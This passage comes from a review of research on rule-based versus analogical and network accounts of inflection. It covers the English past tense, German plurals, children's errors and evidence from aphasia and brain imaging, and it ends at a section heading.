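A few irregular verbs can make the program's rules too broad. Many speakers say *burnt* and *spelt*, with a *t* where the regular ending would be *d*. Suppose the program has a rule that adds *t* after consonants such as *s*, *p* and *g* (a separate rule turns the *t* into *d* after *g*), and that this rule is right for 300 of 360 verbs. When the program then processes *burnt*, it forms a broader rule that adds *t* after any consonant. This rule is right for 301 of 511 verbs, a reliability of 0.59, so the program would rate *prant* as a fairly good past tense of *pran*, even though *burnt* is the only one of the 151 extra verbs that fits the rule.

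Albright and Hayes added a penalty for broad rules whose success comes from a narrower rule. In the experiment, people gave past-tense forms like *prant* surprisingly high ratings, and the program matched those ratings best with the penalty switched off. Albright and Hayes suspect that Americans rate such forms generously because *burnt* sounds literary to them. They may be right, but the penalty still has no experimental support.

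### Islands of reliability

Albright and Hayes use the term "islands of reliability" for groups of verbs that follow a pattern more consistently than verbs in general. The best-known island for an irregular pattern is the set of verbs in *-ing*, many of which change their vowel as *cling* does. Regular verbs have islands too. Every English verb that ends in *f*, *s*, *sh* or the *th* of *bath* is regular, as in *laughed*, *missed* and *wished*. A speaker with a single rule for all verbs would not need this fact, but the program finds it automatically and gives the rule for these verbs an especially high score.

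Albright and Hayes trained the program on 4,253 verbs, 218 of them irregular, and used its scores to choose invented verbs for people to judge. The invented verbs were all made of common English beginnings and endings. *Blafe* is in an island of reliability for the regular ending, *spling* is in one for an irregular change, *bize* is in both kinds and *gude* is in neither. Forty-one people filled in the missing past tenses in sentences, including one about a friend who once had the chance to *rife*. Twenty-one of them also rated possible past tenses, such as *rifed* and *rofe*.

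People strongly preferred regular forms overall. Irregular forms did better on an irregular island, as expected. The new result was that regular forms also did better on a regular island. A listener who has only the rule "add *-ed* to a verb" should find *blafed* and *guded* equally good.

Prasada and Pinker had noticed that a tempting irregular form makes the regular one sound worse. They explained this by partial blocking, in which *splinged* may sound bad only because *splung* comes to mind. Albright and Hayes tested this explanation and found that competition between the two forms could not explain the whole effect. The competition also worked in both directions, since some irregular forms sounded worse when the verb was on a regular island.

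The program's scores correlated with people's responses to individual verbs, as the table shows. *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) reused the data to test modern neural networks and recalculated the program's fit.

| Responses | Source of the figure | Regular forms | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Albright and Hayes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Ratings | Corkery and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.48 |
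| Forms people produced | Albright and Hayes | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Forms people produced | Corkery and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Regular and irregular forms need separate correlations. Otherwise, as Corkery and colleagues point out, a model that gave every regular form a 1 and every irregular form a 0 would seem to perform well. The program predicts ratings fairly well, but it predicts almost nothing about which irregular forms people will produce (a correlation of 0.14). Ratings are the fairer test because the program was designed to score forms.

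### Comparing whole words

A single-mechanism account predicts such an effect of resemblance on regular forms. To test whether analogy alone could explain the results, Albright and Hayes also built a purely analogical model. They adapted the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky had developed to explain how people categorize things. It has no rules, only stored examples.

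The model first works out how different the new verb is from each known verb, sound by sound, and calls this distance d. It converts distance into similarity with the formula

similarity = e^(−(d/s)^p)

where s and p control how fast similarity fades with distance. In the model's general form, the score for a change, such as *i* to *u*, is the total similarity of the new verb to all the known verbs that undergo this change, divided by its total similarity to all known verbs.

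Suppose s is 0.4 and p is 1, and a new verb is 0.2 away from each of three irregular verbs and 0.8 away from each of twenty regular ones. Its similarity is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, to each irregular verb and e^(−2), or 0.14, to each regular verb. The totals are 1.82 and 2.71, so the irregular change gets 1.82/4.53, or 0.40, and the regular ending gets 0.60. A few very similar verbs can therefore have nearly as much effect as many less similar ones.

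In this model, known verbs can resemble the new verb in different ways. One may share its beginning and another its vowel, and both add to the score. Albright and Hayes found that this flexibility hurt the model in two ways. It could not find patterns that need an abstract description, such as the one shared by *laugh*, *miss* and *wish*, which have little in common as whole words but end in the same type of consonant. It also gave high scores to implausible forms that rested on one very similar verb. Hayes mentions *gozz* as the past tense of *gezz*, by analogy with *get/got*, and *zed* as the past tense of *zay*, by analogy with *say/said*. People generally do not produce such forms.

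Albright and Hayes concluded that neither a single regular rule nor analogy, the comparison of whole words, could explain their results. Their case against analogy is weaker than their case against a single rule, because it depends on which analogical model one tests. Royal Skousen's Analogical Modeling of Language, an older rival, fit their data poorly at every setting they tried, but its defenders dispute that analogy itself is inadequate. When researchers later used both the rule learner and the Generalized Context Model to predict adults' choices, each explained something that the other missed.

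The comparison is also weak evidence about neural networks, because a network can learn to rely on the end of a verb and ignore the beginning, which the Generalized Context Model cannot do. However, a network may lack the program's rule for verbs unlike any it has learned from. The program gave the right past tense for *ploamph* and for *out-Bach*, as in "Handel out-Bached Bach", although the last sound of *Bach* (in the German pronunciation) does not occur in English verbs. It could inflect *out-Bach* because it describes sounds by their features, and this sound shares features with *f* and *k*.

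### What children do with *bredge*

Adults know thousands of verbs, and after inflecting forty invented ones in a row they may start to think that the experimenter does not want *-ed* every time. Ben Ambridge therefore asked children to rate Albright and Hayes's verbs. Resemblance to regular verbs affected the ratings of nine- and ten-year-olds but not of six- and seven-year-olds. But rating words is an unnatural task for a young child, and the debate began with overregularizations that children produce in speech. In *Children's Acquisition of the English Past‐Tense*, Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018) asked children to produce the forms.

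They showed cartoons of animals doing unfamiliar things to 72 children, 18 in each of four age groups. The children heard, for example, that a duck likes to *bredge* and does it every day, and then had to say what it did yesterday. Each child did this for 40 verbs, spread over two days. The pairing of verbs with cartoons was random, to prevent the meaning of the action from influencing the ending. The youngest children often did not produce a past tense at all:

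| Age | *-ed* form | Irregular form | Present tense (*bredges*) | *-ed* as a share of *-ed* and irregular forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 27% | 4% | 36% | 88% |
| 5–6 | 38% | 2% | 47% | 95% |
| 6–7 | 83% | 4% | 2% | 96% |
| 9–10 | 81% | 6% | 1% | 94% |

Blything and colleagues analyzed only the *-ed* and irregular forms to see what made children choose one over the other. They measured each verb's resemblance to real verbs with the Generalized Context Model and with Albright and Hayes's rule learner. On both measures, children were more likely to use *-ed* if the verb resembled regular verbs. This effect shrank with age on the first measure and showed no change on the second.

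Blything and colleagues took this as evidence for a single mechanism, but the evidence is limited. The analysis concerns the choice between irregular forms and *-ed*, and only 4 per cent of the 2,880 responses, or about 115, were irregular. The five- and six-year-olds produced about 14 of these. The study also found no significant effect of resemblance to irregular verbs, which both accounts predict and which adults reliably show. Blything and colleagues suggest that the procedure may have encouraged regular forms in general. If it did, the experiment may not have been a sensitive test of either effect.

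By this time Pinker and Ullman had written that their theory allows people to store regular forms but does not require it. Resemblance can therefore affect regular verbs, because some of them are in memory. Blything and colleagues object that this is the single-mechanism account with a default rule "bolted on", and that nobody has specified when speakers use the rule and when they use analogy. They think the revised theory still predicts a larger effect of resemblance for irregular verbs, which always depend on memory, than for regular ones. Neither the children they tested nor Albright and Hayes's adults showed this difference. In the adults' ratings the correlation was 0.49 for irregular verbs and 0.58 for regular ones.

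The objection is fair for ordinary verbs, because a theory that allows both storage and rules can accommodate almost any effect of resemblance. But it doesn't make the rule unnecessary, because *ploamphed* and *out-Bached* still need an explanation. Blything and colleagues agree that a network might have more difficulty with these forms than a learner that has formed a general rule. They also accept that their results cannot distinguish a network from Albright and Hayes's many rules.

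### "Flied out" and the role of meaning

Pinker and Prince had traced the regular past tense in *flied out* to the verb's origin in a noun. An alternative explanation is that the verb is regular because its meaning has drifted. Hitting a ball that a fielder catches is very different from flying, so in a network that receives meanings as well as sounds, the link to *flew* might be too weak to produce the irregular form.

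In *Why No Mere Mortal Has Ever Flown Out to Center Field* (1991), Kim, Pinker and colleagues argued that no account based on meaning could replace grammatical notions such as "root" and still match the way people extend past tenses to new verbs. A verb does not seem to become regular just because its meaning is far from the literal one. For example, people say that a company *went* bankrupt and that its owner *caught* a cold. According to Prasada and Pinker, the people in these experiments were consistent in how willing they were to use regular and irregular forms for words of different grammatical types, although they had not been taught the principle and were not aware of it.

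The psychologist Michael Ramscar challenged this in 2002. He argued that people form past tenses by analogy with verbs similar in both sound and meaning, and that even the regular past tense needs no rule. In his experiments, people read an invented verb in a passage that gave it a meaning close to a real verb it rhymed with. Critics who re-examined his claims first repeated the experiment with the verb *splink* and got the same result. People favoured *splank* if the passage suggested drinking and *splinked* if it suggested blinking. The verb sounded the same both times, so meaning must have made the difference.

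McClelland and Patterson expect this sensitivity to meaning from a network but not from a rule. On both accounts, however, similar words can influence irregular forms such as *splank*. The preference for *splinked* in the blinking passage may only show that nothing there brought *drank* to mind. Readers may also have understood *splink* as a playful variant of *drink*, much as *overdrink* is a kind of drinking. In that case, the dual-mechanism account predicts that *splink* would inherit the irregular past tense. Evidence against the rule itself would have to show that meaning changes how acceptable *-ed* is on a verb with no irregular rival.

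Ramscar's result also does not show that a verb's grammatical origin is irrelevant. Verbs made from nouns usually differ in meaning from the irregular verbs they sound like, so explanations based on origin and on meaning tend to predict the same past tense. The predictions differ when a verb comes from a noun but stays close in meaning to the irregular verb. For example, a host might *drink* his guests, meaning that he supplies them with drinks. The past tense would be *drinked* if origin decides and *drank* if closeness of meaning decides.

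## From 1992: The German plural as a test of frequency

Researchers cannot use the English past tense to separate the effect of a default from that of a majority, because *-ed* is both. Clahsen (1999), in *Lexical entries and rules of language*, also pointed out that most regular past tenses have a separable ending, as in *walk-ed*, and most irregular ones, such as *came*, do not. If people treat *walked* and *came* differently, the cause could be a rule, the number of similar verbs or the presence of an ending.

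German plurals help with both problems. *Hunde* ("dogs") and *Kinder* ("children") have endings although no general rule produces them, and the ending that behaves most like a default, *-s*, is rare. From 1992 the linguist Harald Clahsen, together with Marcus, Pinker and others, used these facts to argue against the idea that regular endings spread to new words because so many words already take them. Joan Bybee had stated that idea in 1991, writing that speakers can learn every kind of pattern by the same process and that the differences between patterns depend largely on how many words follow each one.

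### How rare *-s* is, and where it appears

Marcus, Brinkmann and colleagues (1993), in *German Inflection*, took their counts from CELEX, a database of mostly written German. They estimated that 7.2 per cent of nouns take *-s* and that these nouns make up only 1.9 per cent of noun tokens. Clahsen put these figures beside two counts of speech:

| Ending | CELEX: share of types | CELEX: share of tokens | Speech to children: share of types | 200 most common nouns in interviews |
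|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-(e)n* | 68% | 65% | 53% | 42% |
| *-e* | 22% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| *-er* | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| *-s* | 7% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| none | not counted | not counted | not counted | 12% |

Estimates of how many German nouns take the plural *-s* vary, partly because some counts leave out nouns whose plural has no ending. This raises the share of every other plural. Nakisa and Hahn included these nouns and found that 3.9 per cent of all nouns take *-s*, as do 6.6 per cent of nouns that are not compounds. In every count, *-s* is far less common than *-(e)n* and *-e*.

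Yet German speakers use this rare ending in a wide range of circumstances:

- *Names.* The plural of the car model Kadett is *Kadetts*, but cadets are *Kadetten*.
- *Acronyms and shortened words.* Limited companies are *GmbHs*, and West Germans (*Westdeutsche*) are *Wessis*.
- *Words that are not normally nouns.* "Ifs and buts" are *Wenns und Abers*.
- *Imitations of sounds.* Cuckoos are *Kuckucks*, and a child may call dogs *Wauwaus*.
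- *Many loanwords.* Examples are *Cafés*, *Kiosks* and *Labels*, although *Kabel* ("cable"), which rhymes with *Label*, does not change in the plural.

Marcus and colleagues argued that the only thing these words have in common is that speakers cannot form their plurals by analogy with ordinary German nouns. Like the English regular plural, *-s* also does not appear inside compounds. A meeting of socialists is a *Sozialistentreffen*, which contains the plural *-en*, but speakers do not use *Sozis*, the plural of the short form *Sozi*, to make *Sozistreffen*.

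Loanwords are the least clear case on the list. In 1988 the linguist Klaus-Michael Köpcke examined 182 recent borrowings and found that only about half took *-s*. Marcus and colleagues replied that a borrowed word can come to count as an ordinary German noun and then take an ordinary ending, or none, as with *Computer*. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to test for any particular loanword, because its plural is the main sign of whether speakers still regard it as foreign.

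### The same noun as a thing and as a surname

Köpcke had also asked German speakers for the plurals of 50 invented nouns, and they did not generally choose *-s*. Feminine nouns ending in an unstressed *-e* nearly always got *-(e)n*, while one-syllable masculine and neuter nouns tended to get *-e*. According to Clark's *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (2001), people used *-s* often only for nouns ending in a full vowel, as *Auto* does, and they did so 69 per cent of the time.

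Marcus and colleagues objected that Köpcke had presented each noun in isolation. People presumably take a bare noun for an ordinary German word and give it the ending of similar words, which the dual-mechanism account also predicts. A test for a default has to present the noun in a context where its resemblance to known nouns should not matter.

They therefore made up 24 one-syllable nouns. Half rhymed with irregular nouns, as *Pund* rhymes with *Hund*. The other half, such as *Fneik* and *Plaupf*, combined sounds in ways that no German word does. Forty adults from northern Germany met each noun in a sentence that introduced it as an ordinary word, a surname or a foreign word. In one sentence, they were asked whether they knew that "this little thingamajig" was a *Klot*. They then rated sentences about three of these things in a toolbox, each with a different plural. The table gives the average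 ratings, where 5 means "perfectly natural". For each noun, the researchers compared *-s* with whichever other ending each participant had rated highest.

| Invented noun | *-s*, rhyming nouns | *-s*, non-rhyming nouns | Best other ending, rhyming nouns | Best other ending, non-rhyming nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary word | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| As a foreign word | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
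| As a surname | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

People preferred an ending other than *-s* for a thing called a *Pund* but *-s* for a family called Pund, and for surnames it made no difference whether the noun rhymed with an existing word. A network that receives only the sound of a word cannot separate these two cases, just as it cannot distinguish *ring* from *wring*. The result therefore rules out any model with only sounds as input, including the networks of the 1980s and early 1990s, as a complete account of German plurals.

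It does not rule out a network whose input also marks whether a word is a name. Marcus and colleagues accepted that such a network could presumably learn to put *-s* on names, but argued that nothing would lead it to prefer *-s* for ordinary nouns with strange sounds. The evidence for these nouns is much weaker. The rating of *-s* rose from 3.3 to 3.6 when the noun did not rhyme, but never exceeded that of the best other ending. Rhyme affected the ratings for ordinary nouns but not for names. This difference was statistically significant across participants but not across the invented nouns, so it may not hold for other nouns.

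In *Learning different regularities* (2001), the psychologist Gisela Szagun gave a simpler explanation of the results. She argued that names and loanwords take *-s* in the German that everyone hears, so the participants were applying a pattern they had learned. She also noted that none of the invented nouns ended in an unstressed vowel, the one kind of ending that calls for *-s* in ordinary words. Her explanation accounts for the names and the foreign words, but defenders of the dual-mechanism account can object that it requires speakers to learn a separate pattern for each of the varied circumstances in which *-s* appears.

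### Writing plurals instead of rating them

In *No default plural marker in Modern High German*, Zaretsky, Müller and Lange (2016) gave 585 adults the same 24 nouns, presented only as ordinary words, and asked them to write down the first plural that came to mind.

| Ending | Rhyming nouns | Non-rhyming nouns |
|---|---|---|
| *-e* | 45% | 47% |
| *-(e)n* | 20% | 28% |
| *-s* | 8% | 16% |
| *-e* with umlaut | 15% | 7% |
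| *-er* | 12% | 3% |

The share of *-s* doubled when a noun had no rhymes, which is the direction the dual-mechanism account predicts. But *-(e)n* gained just as many percentage points, and *-e* remained by far the most common choice. Once Zaretsky and colleagues controlled for other properties of the nouns, such as gender and final sound, rhyme had no significant effect on any ending, but gender did. People chose *-(e)n* more often for nouns presented as feminine, and *-e* more often for nouns presented as masculine or neuter.

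Zaretsky and colleagues concluded that German has no default plural. For ordinary nouns, though, the two experiments agree better than this suggests, because the people who rated plurals in 1993 also preferred another ending to *-s*. A person can find several plurals acceptable but write only one, so an ending with a middling rating may seldom be anyone's first choice. The 2016 experiment also left out surnames and foreign words, which had provided the best evidence for a default. It does show that German speakers rarely fall back on *-s* just because a noun sounds strange.

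A defender of the default could reply that the non-rhyming nouns were not strange enough. *Pröng*, for example, rhymes with no common German noun, but familiar nouns ending in the same consonant, such as *Ding* ("thing") and *Gang* ("walk"), take *-e*. About 61 per cent of people gave *Pröng* this ending, whether or not they met it as feminine. Memory can evidently supply an ending for a noun that has no rhymes. This reply saves the theory but leaves no independent way to tell when memory should fail.

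### Regular endings that are not the default

Clahsen and his colleagues divided German plurals into one regular ending, *-s*, and a set of irregular ones stored in memory. Clark objected that although a default ending must be regular, a regular ending need not be the default. Feminine nouns ending in an unstressed *-e*, such as *Straße*, take *-n* so reliably that a rule could produce their plurals. Martina Penke and Marion Krause argued similarly in 2002 that these predictable *-n* plurals are regular although *-n* is not the default. On this view, German would have rules for particular kinds of noun and a default rule for the rest, which is closer to Albright and Hayes's many rules than to a single rule plus memory.

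Köpcke's participants gave *-s* to only some kinds of noun, so Clark said he would count it against a model of German if the model put *-s* on every new word.

Some of Clahsen's own evidence came from reaction times. He and his colleagues compared *-s* with *-er*, which is also rare, so they could rule out the possibility that any difference arose because one ending was in the majority. They asked people to decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. On average, people recognised common *-er* plurals in 587 milliseconds and uncommon ones in 671, but they took about as long to recognise common *-s* plurals (650) as uncommon ones (654). People normally recognise stored words faster when the words are common, so this suggests that they store *-er* plurals and assemble *-s* plurals from their parts.

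In a second experiment, people heard one word and then judged a written one. Hearing *Ponys* helped them recognise *Pony* almost as much as hearing *Pony* did. They took 565 milliseconds after the plural and 558 after the same word, compared with 645 after an unrelated word. Hearing an *-er* plural such as *Nester* ("nests") helped them less with *Nest*. They took 550 milliseconds after the plural, 531 after the same word and 568 after an unrelated one.

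These results are hard to explain by the number of nouns that take each ending. They are weaker as evidence for a single regular ending, because *-er* is the least productive ending and the easiest to contrast with *-s*. If people also assemble *Straßen* from its parts, as Penke and Krause's argument implies, then *-s* plurals are not the only ones that people assemble rather than store.

The Düsseldorf and MIT researchers' second German example was the past participle, which ends in *-t* for regular verbs (*gekauft*, "bought") and in *-n* for most irregular ones (*gelaufen*, "run"). Marcus and colleagues reported that *-t* behaved as a default although fewer than half of German verbs take it. The proportion depends on which verbs are counted. Among 1,000 common verbs, 448 are regular and 502 belong to the main irregular class, but in the whole of CELEX 78 per cent of verbs are regular. Bybee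 argued that *-t* does have the higher type frequency. Clahsen objected that her count covered only a list of basic verbs, but his own larger count also puts *-t* well ahead. The participle is therefore a poor example of a default without a majority, and the argument depends mostly on the plural.

### What German children do

If *-s* is the default, children should fall back on it when they do not know a plural. In 1992 Clahsen, Monika Rothweiler, Andreas Woest and Marcus published a study of children's spontaneous speech. According to Szagun, their evidence that *-s* was the most frequent error came from a single child. Other children in the study overused *-n*, the most common ending, as a frequency account would predict.

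Clahsen's group based an argument on compounds. The more often a child overused *-n*, the more often the same child left it out of compounds that need it, which would turn *Blumenvase* ("flower vase") into *Blumevase* (the correlation was 0.69). If default plurals cannot go inside compounds, a child who has mistaken *-n* for the default should do this. A later experiment with 66 children between three and eight found the same link. When children overused an ending, they dropped it from compounds 88 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for other endings. Frequency alone does not obviously predict this link, which is among the better evidence that children treat one ending differently from the others, although it does not show that the ending is *-s*.

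The same 66 children also named objects and then gave their plurals. Of the wrong endings they used, 58.5 per cent were *-s*, 26.2 per cent *-e* and 14.6 per cent *-(e)n*. The objects had uncommon names, such as *Fassung* ("socket"), so the children may often have had no memorised plural to use. Szagun objected to a similar experiment by Susanne Bartke because the words that needed *-s* included *Auto* and *Bonbon* ("sweet"), which young children know well and may have brought *-s* to mind.

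Children judged invented plurals much as adults did. Thirty-seven children aged three to six preferred *-s* to *-(e)n* for names and for ordinary nouns that did not rhyme with real ones. The experimenters offered only these two endings, although the children could suggest a third. Adults most often write *-e* for such nouns, so the preference for *-s* over *-(e)n* is weak evidence that children would choose *-s* if every ending were offered.

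Szagun collected much denser records of natural speech. She recorded six children for two hours every five or six weeks between the ages of one year four months and three years eight months, and made fewer recordings of others. The children made mistakes in 3 to 16 per cent of their plurals, depending on age. One child's first correct and first incorrect plurals came in the same recording, and the longest gap between the two for any child was about 27 weeks. Szagun saw no sign of a long period of memorised, error-free plurals before the children discovered a rule.

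The children wrongly added *-s* about as often as *-n*, although far more nouns take *-n*. They mostly added *-s* to nouns ending in *-er*, as in *Tigers* for *Tiger*, and much less to those ending in *-el* or *-en*, although all three types normally take no ending. German speakers pronounce a final *-er* like an unstressed vowel, and nouns that end in such a vowel, like *Auto*, take *-s*. Szagun concluded that the children were extending a pattern based on sound, even though the overall rate of *-s* errors at first seems to favour the default.

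A default that applies regardless of sound should not favour *-er* over *-el*, so this is good evidence against the claim that the children used *-s* as a default. The evidence would be stronger if Szagun had compared error rates instead of numbers of errors, since the children may have used more nouns ending in *-er*.

In a commentary on Clahsen's article, the psychologists Heike Behrens and Michael Tomasello argued that a child who hears *-en* far more often than *-s* has no obvious way of knowing that only *-s* is a separate ending to attach by rule. Clahsen answered that children first memorise all plurals and later identify the endings. Behrens and Tomasello replied that this doesn't explain how children identify the right one. They thought that *-s* gradually becomes something like a default, without a separate mechanism from the start, because the sound of a noun restricts it less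 than the other endings.

### Does a default rule help a model?

Nakisa and Hahn tested the default rule by adding it to programs that worked without it. They trained three programs on about half of the 8,598 non-compound German nouns in their list and tested them on the rest. Each program received the sounds of a noun's singular and chose among 15 types of plural. The first copied the plural type of the most similar known noun. The second, the Generalized Context Model, weighed the similarity of all known nouns, and the third was a network with a hidden layer.

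They then built a version of each program that followed the dual-mechanism account:

1. They removed all 282 nouns with *-s* from the training list, because a rule was supposed to handle them.
2. They set a threshold for when memory fails. For the first program, this meant that the most similar known noun was too far away. For the other two, it meant that no plural type scored high enough.
3. Whenever memory failed, the program used *-s*.
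4. They tried the full range of thresholds and looked for the best result.

| Program | Without a default rule | With a default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar noun | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Generalized Context Model | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Network | 83.5% | 82.4% |

The rule made all three programs slightly worse. Nakisa and Hahn also give 81.4 per cent for the network with the rule, but this does not affect the conclusion. The score of 83.5 per cent is slightly inflated, because they chose the best of many trained networks by its results on the test nouns. But they chose the thresholds in the same way, so the rule had a similar advantage and still did not help.

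The reason is that German *-s* nouns are mixed in with similar-sounding nouns that take other plurals. A fallback works if the *-s* nouns sound unlike all the others, because then a low score from memory reliably shows that a noun needs *-s*. In German, counting more scores as memory failures catches more of the *-s* nouns, but it also puts *-s* on many nouns that take a different plural.

Nakisa and Hahn used two artificial languages to illustrate when a default would help. Each had five types of plural spread over a two-dimensional map of sounds. Adding a default made the results worse when all five types formed clusters of the same size, but improved them when four formed tight clusters and the fifth was scattered over the whole map. The benefit came from scattered words that lay just outside a cluster. The nearest neighbour of such a word often belonged to the cluster, so copying it gave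 the wrong plural. Copying only very close neighbours, and otherwise using the default, gave the right one. Scattered words far from any cluster did not need the default, because their neighbours were also of the scattered type.

This experiment rules out the claim that a model needs a default rule to predict the plurals of common German nouns. It did not test names, acronyms or shortened words, for which Marcus and colleagues had made their strongest case. Nakisa and Hahn acknowledged this, but added that a single threshold would have to work for both those words and the common nouns, and that nobody had shown that it could.

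Mary Hare, Jeffrey Elman and Kim Daugherty argued in 1995 that a network can acquire a default ending that most words do not take. They attributed the need for a majority to the single-layer design of the 1986 network. A network with hidden units can learn which groups of words follow special patterns and give the default ending to all other words, however few words take it. This undermines the general argument that a rare default must come from a rule.

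Clahsen objected that their network had a single output unit for the whole ending *-ed*, so its designers had built in the default ending. The design also prevented it from producing forms such as *slept* and *went*. These are fair criticisms of the network as a model of how children learn English. They matter less for the question of frequency, since a network given an ending must still learn which words take it.

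German common nouns apparently lack the layout that such a network needs, because the *-s* nouns lie too close to the others. The layout might exist if the input also marked words as names, acronyms or foreign words, but Nakisa and Hahn noted in 1996 that no existing model tried to cover that full range.

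## 1997–2021: Brain damage, brain imaging and the case for separate systems

If speakers make *walked* with a rule and retrieve *sang* from memory, the two processes may depend on different parts of the brain, and an injury could damage one but not the other. If a single network makes both forms, it is less obvious why an injury would affect them differently. Researchers looked for such differences in people with brain damage and in brain scans of healthy people.

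### Patients with opposite difficulties

If a patient inflects regular verbs better than irregular ones after a stroke, the reason may simply be that irregular verbs are harder, so any injury would affect them more. But if another patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases. Neuropsychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation and have traditionally taken it as a sign of two separate systems.

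Ullman, Corkin and colleagues (1997), in *A Neural Dissociation Within Language*, reported a neural dissociation for the past tense. Patients were given a verb in a sentence about the present and had to supply its past-tense form in a matching sentence about yesterday. The main list had 20 regular and 20 irregular verbs, and the test also included invented verbs such as *plag*.

Two of the patients had aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. One, FCL, had damage towards the front of the left hemisphere and spoke haltingly, with few grammatical endings. FCL gave the correct past tense for 69 per cent of the irregular verbs, 20 per cent of the regular ones and 5 per cent of the invented ones. The other, JLU, had damage further back, and spoke fluently but had trouble finding words. JLU got 90 per cent of the regular verbs right but only 63 per cent of the irregular ones,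 and often gave forms like *digged*.

Degenerative diseases showed a similar contrast. Alzheimer's disease damages the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, more than the frontal areas, and patients had more trouble with irregular verbs. Parkinson's disease affects the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control movement, and patients had more trouble with regular verbs. Huntington's disease damages other parts of the basal ganglia and causes involuntary movements. Patients with Huntington's added too many regular endings, as in *walkeded* and *dugged*, but did not make comparable errors with irregular patterns, such as *dugug*.

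Ullman and his co-workers linked these results to two kinds of memory. They proposed that declarative memory, which stores facts and events and depends largely on the temporal lobes, also holds words and irregular forms. Procedural memory, which people use to learn skills and habits, would also run the rules of grammar, using frontal areas and the basal ganglia. Ullman later set out the theory more fully in *Contributions of memory circuits to language* (2004). The theory makes predictions about more than verbs. Among the Alzheimer's patients, trouble with irregular verbs was associated with trouble finding words. Among the Parkinson's patients, trouble with regular verbs was associated with reduced movement on the right side of the body, which the left hemisphere controls.

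### One network, damaged in two places

In 1999 Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg published a network that could lose regular or irregular verbs to different degrees, depending on where they damaged it. It had units for the sounds it received, units for the sounds it produced, and, between them, a set of units meant to represent meaning. This middle set contained one unit for each verb and one for "past tense". As McClelland and Patterson describe the training, the network learned to do several things with the same connections:

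- It turned the sound of a verb into its meaning and also repeated the sound.
- It turned a verb's meaning into its sound.
- It produced the past tense when the past-tense unit was on and it received the verb as either a sound or a meaning.

Damage to the meaning units hurt irregular verbs most. The network's connections tend to add the regular ending to everything, and a unit specific to *take* helps it produce *took* instead. Damage to the sound units hurt invented verbs most, because these verbs have no meaning units and the network can only work from their sound. Joanisse later summarised the theory as one type of mechanism distributed over several brain regions.

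Pinker and Ullman objected that the "semantic" units contained no meanings. The units, one per verb, amounted to a mental dictionary, and the rule-and-memory account already predicts that damage to the dictionary will impair irregular verbs. Pinker and Ullman also noted that damage to the sound units made regular verbs no harder than irregular ones, so the network did not reproduce FCL's pattern.

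The evidence is mixed on whether irregular verbs depend on word meaning. Patients who lose knowledge of word meanings often have particular trouble with irregular verbs. But the neuropsychologist Michele Miozzo described a patient who understood words but could not retrieve their forms, and who had trouble with irregular verbs only. Other patients have lost word meanings without particular trouble with irregular verbs. These cases suggest that irregular forms depend on knowledge of particular words, which is distinct from knowledge of their meanings but often damaged along with it.

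### Are regular past tenses harder to say?

The regular ending always adds at least one sound to a verb, while most irregular changes do not. *Blinked* has two consonants before its vowel and three after it, whereas *thought* has one on each side. People with nonfluent aphasia often have trouble producing complicated strings of sounds, so they might do badly on regular verbs even if they have not lost the rule for adding the ending.

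Bird, Lambon Ralph and colleagues tested this explanation in *Deficits in phonology and past-tense morphology* (2003). They screened 50 people with nonfluent aphasia after a stroke and chose ten who did better on irregular verbs than regular ones and were willing to take many more tests. They tested them on 34 regular and 34 irregular verbs whose past tenses had the same arrangement of consonants and vowels, such as *tried* and *slid*. They also matched the two sets for frequency and for how easily the verbs call up a mental image. The table gives the percentage of correct past tenses.

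| Task | Screening list: irregular | Screening list: regular | Matched list: irregular | Matched list: regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 37 | 20 | 26 | 29 |
| Repeating a spoken word | 68 | 47 | 65 | 64 |
| Reading aloud | 44 | 24 | 41 | 27 |

With the matched verbs, the advantage for irregular verbs disappeared in two of the three tasks. Bird and colleagues thought it remained in reading partly because some irregular past tenses, such as *ground* and *left*, are also other words, and these patients read concrete words more easily than abstract ones.

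The result weakens the case that the patients had lost a rule, but it has limits. The researchers had selected patients who did better on irregular verbs, so part of that advantage was probably chance and would have shrunk on a second test. The patients also failed on about seven verbs in ten in sentence completion, so a difference would have been hard to detect. A defender of the rule could add that patients may have memorised common regular forms such as *tried*. Still, repetition scores for regular verbs rose from 47 to 64 per cent when the words were simpler, as expected if complexity had been the main obstacle.

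Ullman's group had tried to rule out this explanation for Parkinson's disease. They retested four patients on verbs with matching final consonants, such as *heard* and *stirred*, and the patients still did better on irregular verbs (87 per cent against 70). Bird and colleagues replied that the beginnings of the verbs did not match. The list paired *ate* with *stayed* and *made* with *played*, and only the regular verb in each pair starts with two consonants.

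Listening tests gave less clear results. Bird and colleagues asked patients whether two spoken words were the same or different. The patients were as bad at telling *man* from *manned* as at telling *men* from *mend*, although *mend* is not an inflected form of *men*, which points to a general difficulty with sounds. However, another group found that patients took longer to detect a difference when it was a real past-tense ending, even when they were as accurate as on other pairs. *The processing of English regular inflections* reported that a final *t* or *d* slowed people down only when the end of the word had the sound pattern of a regular past tense.

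Holland, Brindley and colleagues (2012), in *They played with the trade*, looked for the same difference in 18 healthy adults, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The participants watched a silent film while hearing *play* repeated, with an occasional *played*. In other sessions they heard *tray* with an occasional *trade*, or the invented *kway* with an occasional *kwayed*. All three changes produced a response about 130 milliseconds after the added *d*. The response was stronger on the left side of the brain, especially for *played* and *kwayed*. The brain may treat a possible ending differently from the same sound in *trade*, but this could reflect either a rule or the weaker link between an ending and a meaning.

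The deficit in regular verbs may also be limited to English. In *Broca's area and inflectional morphology*, none of the German speakers with nonfluent aphasia had a selective problem with regular inflection, and most did worse on irregular forms.

### The exchange of 2002

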